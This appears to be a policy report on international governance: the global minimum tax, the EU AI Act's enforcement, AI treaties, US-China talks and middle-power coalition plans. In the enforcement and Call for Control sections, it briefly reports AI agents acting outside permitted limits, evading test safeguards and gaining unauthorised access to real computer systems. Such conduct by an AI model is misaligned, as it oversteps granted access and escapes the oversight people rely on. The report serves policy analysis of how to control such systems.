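The global minimum tax applies to foreign companies with subsidiaries in a participating country, and the EU's AI Act applies to those that offer AI models in the EU. The EU's carbon charge, by contrast, applies to goods as they cross the border. Governments copy the minimum tax into their own laws from a shared template, and the AI Act is EU legislation, so neither is a treaty that binds its members once enough of them ratify it. A company's home government does not have to agree to either, and the United States has objected to both.

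### Three ways to collect the same tax

A multinational group can move its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the group's other subsidiaries for using them. This shifts profits to the low-tax country, and governments that want to keep those profits are under pressure to cut their own rates. In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for large multinationals. They negotiated it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

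The tax covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Each group calculates its effective tax rate, the tax it pays as a share of its profit, separately for every country where it operates. If the rate in any country is below 15 percent, the group owes a top-up tax.

Suppose a group earns €100 million in a low-tax country and pays €10 million in tax there. Its effective rate is 10 percent, so it owes another €5 million to reach the 15 percent minimum. The OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) explains that the low-tax country can collect this first if it has a domestic top-up tax. Otherwise, the country where the group's parent company is based can collect it from the parent.

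If the parent's country has not adopted the rules either, a participating country that is home to a parent company lower down the group can collect the tax. If none does, a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule applies, under which participating countries where the group has subsidiaries refuse some of the deductions those subsidiaries would normally claim. At a tax rate of 25 percent, for example, refusing €20 million of deductions raises €5 million. If several countries use the backstop, they divide the amount according to the number of employees and the value of the tangible assets the group has in each.

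A country that doesn't use the backstop gets no share, and the others divide the whole amount. So the group owes roughly the same no matter how many countries take part, as long as it has enough business in those that do. The OECD's *FAQs on Model GloBE Rules* (2025) therefore describes adoption by a "critical mass" of countries as sufficient.

The actual tax is somewhat lower, because a group can leave out profit equal to 5 percent of its payroll and tangible assets in the country. If the group in the example had a payroll of €100 million and buildings and machinery worth €200 million, €15 million of its profit would be exempt. It would owe 5 percent of the remaining €85 million, or €4.25 million. The exempt percentages are higher during a ten-year transition.

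### Why low-tax countries adopted it

These rules change what a low-tax country gains by staying out. A low rate no longer saves a large multinational much money, because another government can collect the difference between that rate and the minimum. If the country introduces its own top-up tax, the company pays the same total and the country keeps the revenue.

Several low-tax countries drew that conclusion. Bermuda, which had not taxed corporate profits, introduced a 15 percent tax in 2025, and Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates introduced domestic top-up taxes the same year. Bermuda's tax applies only to multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million, the same threshold as in the global rules. That choice is hard to explain without the minimum tax, which makes it unusually good evidence that an agreement changed what governments did.

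The backstop also protects participating countries' own companies. A government that taxes its multinationals' foreign profits puts them at a disadvantage against rivals from countries that do not, but the backstop makes those rivals pay too.

The countries that joined the 2021 agreement did not have to adopt the tax, but they agreed to accept its use by others. The United States gave that political consent under Joe Biden, though Congress never enacted the rules. Republicans objected especially to the backstop, under which France, for example, could tax an American group's French subsidiary more if a sister company in Texas had paid too little tax.

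### How the United States won an exemption

Donald Trump said in January 2025 that the agreement did not apply in the United States, and threatened a retaliatory tax on countries that used it against American companies, according to Insurance Journal's *G7 Agrees to Avoid Higher Taxes for US and UK Companies* (2025). In May the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that included such a measure, Section 899. It would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", a term that expressly included the backstop. Their rates would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points above the normal rate.

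Section 899 would have hurt investors in many of the countries that had adopted the minimum tax, and British businesses told their government they were worried. On 28 June the G7 (2025), seven large democracies including the United States, announced a compromise that would exempt corporate groups with an American parent from both the parent-country rule and the backstop, on their domestic and foreign profits. The G7 called the removal of Section 899 from the American bill "crucial" to the compromise.

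The G7 could not change the rules alone. In January 2026, all 147 countries and territories in the OECD's tax negotiations agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. It exempts multinational groups based in any country that already has its own adequate minimum taxes on their domestic and foreign profits.

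Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* sets out the conditions, which include a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent and a minimum tax of at least 15 percent that covers a substantial part of large groups' domestic income. The United States, with a corporate rate of 21 percent and a 15 percent minimum tax on the largest companies, was the only country on the list when the article appeared. The article suggests that China, India and Brazil might also apply.

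The exemption covers financial years starting in 2026 or later. Before that, a temporary rule shielded a group's profits in its home country from the backstop if the corporate tax rate there was at least 20 percent. So the backstop never applied to American companies' domestic profits, the use of it that Republicans had objected to most.

### What survived

American groups still have to pay a domestic top-up tax in every country that has one. For the example group that owes €5 million, the result now depends on the rules in two places.

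| Low-tax country | Parent's country | Who collects the €5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Has a domestic top-up | Any, including the United States | The low-tax country |
| Has none | Applies the parent-country rule | The parent's country |
| Has none | Has not adopted the rules | Other participating countries |
| Has none | Exempt (the United States) | Nobody, under these rules |

In the last case, the American government may still collect some revenue through its own tax on foreign profits. But as the OECD described it in 2025, that tax pools a company's results from several countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. The global rules test each country separately.

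The exemption depends on where a group's top parent is based, so the parent-country rule still applies to a German group that owns its other subsidiaries through a holding company in Delaware.

The same package lets countries offer more generous tax breaks for local spending and production without triggering a top-up tax, within a limit based on a group's payroll and physical assets. The change applies to all groups, not only American ones, and lowers the effective minimum somewhat.

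Wolters Kluwer concludes that the arrangement has "materially weakened" the purpose of the backstop, and that a low-tax country now has less reason to introduce a domestic top-up. The incentive has fallen most for a country that hosts mainly American groups, because no participating government will collect the tax it forgoes. A country that hosts mostly European or Japanese groups still gives away revenue if it has no top-up.

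The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) commits the participating governments to review the arrangement by 2029. They will look for signs that groups are moving their headquarters, or shifting profits to low-tax countries without a top-up tax. They promise to act on any "substantial" risks but have not agreed how. Withdrawing the American exemption would presumably revive the threat of something like Section 899.

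The low-tax countries' new taxes are still in place, and American companies are paying them. But American companies, the largest group of outsiders, are now exempt from the part of the system that could tax a multinational without the cooperation of either its home country or the low-tax country.

### What the EU requires of AI developers

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, cover any company that places such a model on the EU market, whether the company is based in the EU or "in a third country" (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Most developers from elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU.

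All developers of these models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). There are exceptions for some freely released models.

Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

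These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce risks. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

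Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

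In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories more predictable supervision and less paperwork. The EU AI Act applies equally to companies that don't sign, but they have to prove their compliance in some other way.

The signatures are weak evidence that the EU has changed how companies manage dangerous models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published their own safety policies before the code existed, so its safety chapter probably required fewer changes from them than from a company without such a policy. As with treaties, those that expected to comply had the least reason to refuse to sign. The code may still keep them from dropping safety practices under competitive pressure.

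### The first months of enforcement

In late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to some of the world's most advanced developers. The Commission did not name them. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

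In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". He reads the AI Office's first requests for information as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

On 11 September a journalist asked the European Commission about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

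Enforcement reported by early December consisted of questions and warnings, so it is too soon to judge the fines. Under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026. In September the company stopped favouring its own services in search results, which suggests that EU penalties can change how a very large American company behaves.

The AI Office may lack the staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In Tech Policy Press's *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, an official said the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

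### Delayed launches and American pressure

A company can avoid EU rules by keeping a product out of the EU. Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator delayed the EU release of Google's chatbot Bard until July 2023, about four months after its first release elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld its new Llama models that could process images from the EU, and Apple held back a set of AI features there until the following spring. But these companies were worried about European privacy and competition law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. Google and Apple eventually released their products in the EU, presumably because a market of about 450 million people was worth the trouble.

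The American government has objected to the AI Act as well. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that when the code took effect, the government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That August, Trump threatened to put tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December, the State Department barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the United States. Those measures were aimed mainly at EU rules on social media and digital markets, but the AI Act could easily become a target too.

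The EU exempted American groups from parts of the minimum tax, but it has not exempted American AI developers from the AI Act. It has postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also asked for a delay and the technical standards were not ready. Lawfare points out that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

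### Do EU rules spread worldwide?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. Companies may follow the EU's rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product is expensive, or other governments may copy the rules.

After the EU required a common charging port, Apple switched the iPhone to it worldwide in 2023. But when the EU made Apple allow other companies' app stores on its phones, Apple did so only in the EU, because software settings can be changed for each country at little cost, whereas a port is part of the hardware.

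Some of the AI Act's rules affect what developers do worldwide, while others can be followed in Europe alone. Training an advanced model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to make a separate one for Europe, and safety tests done for the EU are useful wherever it sells the model. Anyone in the world can read a summary of training data once it is published. But a developer can label AI-generated images, block certain features or delay a release only in Europe. It can also add safeguards only to the European version of a service, so the duty to reduce risks may not protect people elsewhere.

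There is some evidence that governments copy the act. Like the act, South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on high-risk uses and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. A 2025 California law makes leading developers publish safety policies, much as the EU's code does, but California legislators had passed a stricter bill in 2024, before the code existed. Governments with similar concerns about AI can write similar laws independently.

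The claim is therefore plausible for some of the act's rules but unproven for the act as a whole. The best evidence would be a company changing how it treats customers outside Europe because of a duty that only the EU imposes. The duties have not been enforceable long enough to produce many examples.

### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act applies when a company places a model on the EU market. SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. An American or Chinese company can therefore train a very capable model at home and use it there for its own research without meeting the act's requirements for that model.

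A company that offers a model in the EU has to document how it trained the model and assess the risks, so a developer that hopes to sell there has reason to keep records and run tests from the start. But the Commission may first learn of a dangerous model after it exists, and a company that keeps its best system for internal use may never have to submit it.

Some of the incidents that led to the Commission's September warning began in companies' own test environments, where market rules have least effect. The Commission could still question the companies involved, because they sell other models in Europe. It has less influence over a developer with no European revenue or staff. If such a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the Commission can order European platforms to remove it but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

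## The AI agreements that exist, and who is outside them

The EU's AI Act applies to a model only once a company offers it in Europe. Governments have also made wider agreements about AI, but most are political statements or promises to keep talking. The main exception is a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, which had one ratification in late October 2026 and was not yet in force.

### A treaty about people's rights

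The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is mainly about how AI systems affect people. It requires members to protect privacy and equality and make sure that someone is accountable for harm (Council of Europe, 2024). People whose rights a system significantly affects must get enough information to contest its decisions, and a way to complain. Members must also require testing, "where appropriate", before a system is first used, and consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights.

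Enforcement is light. Each member chooses its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the members within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Members settle disputes by negotiation. A member can leave at any time with three to four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the agreements Finke cites.

The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and must announce its choice in a declaration. Even a state that chooses other measures must address the risks that companies create, but the convention doesn't define which measures are enough. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* includes three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles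 to companies, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

The convention also leaves out much of what matters for advanced AI. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that kept a very capable model for its own research would therefore have few duties under the convention, as under the AI Act. If the company's AI agents broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the convention might cover that test because of the harm, though the wording is open to dispute.

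### Four ratifications short

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May.

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. No EU country has signed separately. Unless some do, those three must come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain, all of which have signed. Once both requirements are met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. A fifth ratification in December 2026, for example, would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

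This threshold is very low. The landmine ban needed forty ratifications and reached that number in less than a year. Holdouts have kept the nuclear test ban from taking effect, but no state has a veto over the AI convention. Its progress has been slow because its signatories have not treated ratification as urgent.

States from outside Europe can sign the convention if they took part in the drafting. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, lists them as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China and India are not on the list, so they could join only after the convention is in force, and only if every party consents to inviting them. China has shown no sign of wanting an invitation.

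### What the United States asked for

Shortly after the negotiations ended, Mahmoud Javadi, a researcher at the Brussels School of Governance, described them in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*. He wrote that the United States and its non-European allies pressed for the choice over private companies. He said the EU, whose own law covers both public bodies and companies, gave way because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. He also said the United States had campaign groups excluded from the drafting committee. This is one scholar's account, but the final text does contain the choice he describes.

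In return, the United States signed on the first day, under Joe Biden, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. None of the three has ratified. The American signature alone creates little obligation, and Donald Trump's government has shown no interest in ratifying. The United States is therefore still not a party, even though the Council of Europe accepted its condition. The negotiators of the landmine ban faced a similar choice in Oslo and refused the exceptions the United States wanted, and it did not join that treaty either.

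The concession did little harm, however. A government that wants to regulate companies can still do so, as Norway and the EU have chosen to, but it cannot count on other members doing the same. Canada and Japan might also have stayed away from a stricter text. If a later American president persuades the Senate to approve the convention, the bargain will look better than it does now.

### The Call for Control

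On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page appeal on the most capable AI models. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had evaded the safeguards around tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They made three requests.

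Companies are to develop open safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing". Independent evaluators should have enough access to a model to judge its risks. Governments are to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Countries in every region should be able to get expert help and trusted evaluations. UN members are to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

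The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. Eight of the countries are in the EU, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Norway, Iceland, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova and South Africa. Other leaders can still sign. The first list included the Netherlands but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, the chip industry's other main suppliers outside the United States.

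The Call for Control is not a treaty and creates no legal duties, so a new government in any of the 20 countries could ignore it. It is also hard to make testing mandatory by asking companies to adopt it, because a company cannot impose the rule on its rivals. Lloyd Axworthy's 1996 landmine appeal was also non-binding, but he gave governments a date to return and sign a ban. Støre and Stubb set no date and did not ask for a treaty. That made it easier to get countries with very different interests to sign, and it leaves the hard negotiations for later.

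### Washington rejects global governance

Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI* reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then warned the Security Council against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance". After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington a few days later, Trump said he would rather not integrate with China on AI because the United States was "leading by a lot".

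Trump repeated his opposition at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said some bad elements needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This is compatible with his opposition if he objects to bodies in which many other countries have a vote. He has been willing to discuss limits with the one country whose AI industry rivals America's, and the United States reportedly signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries shortly before the summit.

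### China supports the UN and did not sign

China did not sign the Call for Control either, but it does not share the American objection to international oversight. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that states should soon agree on a "consensus-based global governance framework". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the UN should have the central role, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. When a journalist asked about the American-led declaration in November, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, criticised closed and exclusive "small circles", the Chinese outlet Jiemian reported.

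If adopting rules requires consensus, China can block any rule it dislikes, as India did when it used the consensus rule to hold up the nuclear test ban in Geneva. China could therefore sincerely support a UN framework without ever accepting a strict one.

Xi has emphasized access to AI more than limits on it. In July he urged countries to use open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and offered to help developing countries build their own capacity. He also proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group. Open-source AI appeals to governments that cannot afford American systems, but it is hard to reconcile with testing and control because nobody can recall the copies. China has not had to resolve this conflict because no UN negotiation on binding limits has begun.

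### Britain, France and India

Britain, France and India were not among the Call's first signatories. That is weak evidence of their governments' views, particularly while the list is still open, and their earlier decisions are better evidence.

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and has a government institute that tests advanced models, so it already does some of what the Call requests. It has also signed the Council of Europe convention. But in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which about 60 countries supported. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

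France hosted that summit and signed its declaration. The AI Act already applies there, and the EU's ratification of the convention will bind France once the convention takes effect. In 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act negotiations, partly out of concern for European developers such as the French company Mistral. Germany shared that concern and still signed the Call, so the concern alone may not explain France's caution about it.

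India signed the Paris declaration too, and hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed that summit's voluntary declaration. In Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had argued for common standards and for wider access to the technology, especially for poorer countries. His government decided in 2025 that India did not yet need a separate AI law. India might support an international body that shared expertise and computing power, but be much less interested in one that mainly set limits.

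### What the United Nations has set up

The UN has no treaty on AI, but in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The Dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026.

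In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American vote did not stop the panel from starting work, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly. The panel can still publish assessments without American support, but it may struggle to obtain information from companies that develop the leading models in the United States.

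In September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN consider going further, with a framework convention on AI safeguards modelled on its approach to climate change. A framework convention sets general aims and procedures, and members add specific limits in later agreements. The climate convention of 1992, for example, led to the Kyoto Protocol. Almost every country joined the climate convention because it required little of them at first, and the arguments over who should cut emissions came later.

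Javadi had expected trouble for any binding UN treaty. He thought it plausible that the UN would adopt an ambitious one covering companies and national security, and that the United States, China and many European states would then refuse to join, as the nuclear powers did with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. He still preferred a binding treaty with fewer members, which other states could join over time.

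### A dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, as part of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

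The summit in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

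Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the closest the two countries have come to cooperating on frontier development. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

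The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. If a Chinese company's AI agents attacked an American hospital, a quick message from Beijing might persuade Washington that the attack was an accident. This would help only if the Chinese government already knew about the incident and American officials believed the message. Companies develop most of the leading models, so each government would need a reliable way to learn what has gone wrong inside those companies.

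### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

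Bessent described a more specific result the following day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* first quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower because, unlike the first, it would allow an AI system to choose individual targets once a commander had approved the operation.

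No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the official texts don't show which version the leaders meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The White House did put in writing a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more, but it is harder to hold either side to it.

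Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. United Daily News reported that the second round of the dialogue was set for 27 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

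### What binds, and what covers frontier models

| Agreement | Who takes part | Legally binding? | Does it cover the development of frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Only once in force | Mostly not before release |
| Call for Control | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the Commission president, at first | No | Yes, through requests |
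| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Experts on the panel; UN members in the dialogue | No | The panel can assess it but not limit it |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | No published legal duties | Testing and incidents, with few details |
| US-China understanding on military AI | The United States and China | No written text | No, only military use |

The AI Act has more immediate force for frontier developers than anything in the table. The leaders who signed the Call for Control could adopt similar rules without waiting for the UN. Canada, Australia or Singapore, for example, could require independent testing of advanced models before companies offer them there. Each would have less leverage alone than the EU, because a developer would lose less by staying out of a smaller market.

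## Proposals for an AI coalition that starts without the United States and China

Canada or Singapore could do little alone to influence an American or Chinese AI developer, but a large group of such countries might do more. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy adviser said at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 that nothing would happen if Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, and that Canada needed a coalition to gain bargaining power. Several groups have proposed plans for such a coalition. Some plans would only require AI companies to test their models before selling them, while the most ambitious would threaten the United States and China with economic isolation.

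### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Around the end of 2025, the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI published the most ambitious plan, a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The organisations argue that middle powers cannot win a race to build it, so without an agreement their main option is to side with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence afterwards. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that middle powers will also lose diplomatic influence if companies from the superpowers automate large parts of their economies.

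Members would start by accepting limits on their own AI development and inspections to check compliance. They would also stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent. Since 2000, its members have refused to trade with non-members in certain chemicals useful for making weapons.

The penalties would increase if an outsider's AI research crossed agreed red lines. Members would tighten their export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut off all trade. They would decide in advance which penalty followed which breach, and would all impose it at the same time. An outsider would then know what to expect, and no member would face retaliation alone.

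As a last resort, members would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defense.

Under the plan, the penalties would ideally never go that far. As the coalition grew, staying out would become more damaging, until either superpower could badly hurt the other by joining first and leaving it isolated. The ozone treaty's trade ban worked in a similar way, but the United States supported that treaty from the start.

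### Who would have to sign

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, members would have no obligations under it, and outsiders would have less reason to punish them. The rule doesn't require any particular country to join, so no country would have a formal veto.

The closest thing to a list of candidates is the first group of signatories to the Call for Control, the non-binding appeal that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. The approximate shares below are based on the International Monetary Fund's 2025 GDP estimates, at market exchange rates, and the United Nations' 2025 population estimates.

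| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The Call's first 20 countries | Under 19% | Under 8% |
| The same countries and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% |
| Those and India | 29% | 27% |
| Those without India, but with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 29% | 21% |

The first 20 countries fall short of both the GDP and population thresholds. Adding the rest of the EU would meet the GDP threshold, but the group would still have less than half the required population. Even this count is generous, because it includes the whole EU on the basis of the European Commission president's signature. France did not sign, and EU sanctions normally need the agreement of every member government.

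India could close the population gap alone. Without India, the coalition would need several other very populous countries, whose governments may care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), so the totals may have risen. But signing the Call, a one-page appeal, does not commit a government to an embargo on the United States.

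### Certifying states

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a less hostile way to put pressure on outsiders. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies or individual models, if their regulation of AI met common standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those states. The organisation could also make these trade limits a condition of certification, so that each newly certified state closed another market to uncertified ones.

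Aviation already works partly like this. The UN's aviation organisation audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States also assesses governments itself against that organisation's standards, and it does not let airlines from countries that fail start new American routes. This gives countries that want those routes a reason to change their aviation law, although they are not required to.

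The rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it does not prevent countries from restricting imports from uncertified states, because the restrictions place no obligation on those states and each country controls its own imports. A certification standard is also easier to defend than a rule based on membership, because a state could earn certification without taking sides in a dispute between great powers.

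The import rule would be difficult to enforce for goods made with AI, though, because a customs officer can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified AI system to design a car. The ozone treaty's members gave up on a simpler version of this idea, a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The rule would be more practical for AI services themselves.

Certification suits a world in which all but a few large economies take part. If the United States were uncertified, its trading partners would have to turn away a large and growing share of American companies' products, so they would be tempted to certify it on easy terms instead. The plan also leaves out military AI.

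### Testing as the price of market access

In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed in Project Syndicate that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits, an approach closer to what the EU already does. According to PYMNTS's summary of the plan, governments would also share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to agree on red lines for frontier AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

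LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. Together, these countries have about 29 percent of the world's GDP and about the same share of its population. That is enough to pass both thresholds in the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, though LaForge and Orr ask much less of them than that plan does.

A company might refuse to adapt a model for one small country, but giving up Europe, India and Japan at once would be expensive. Governments could also start without a treaty by passing similar laws and accepting each other's test results. But like the EU's AI Act, such rules would not reach a company that kept its most capable system for its own research.

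Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that even the sales rules would survive. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he accepts that conditions on entering an important market can change how companies develop AI, but he expects developers to ask the American government for help whenever a foreign rule becomes a real burden. He thinks such rules work best when officials can settle them before politicians take much notice, and that AI now gets too much attention for that. The exemption of American companies from parts of the global minimum tax supports his view. But the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have so far survived American objections, although the EU has barely begun to enforce them.

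The United States can also deny access to its AI models. In June 2026 it used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, because of domestic cybersecurity concerns. Leicht (2026) says in *The Moonshot* that American officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies, which also lost access. Countries that plan to bargain with access to their markets therefore need to consider how they would respond if the United States withdrew its models first.

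### MIRI's plan for containing outsiders

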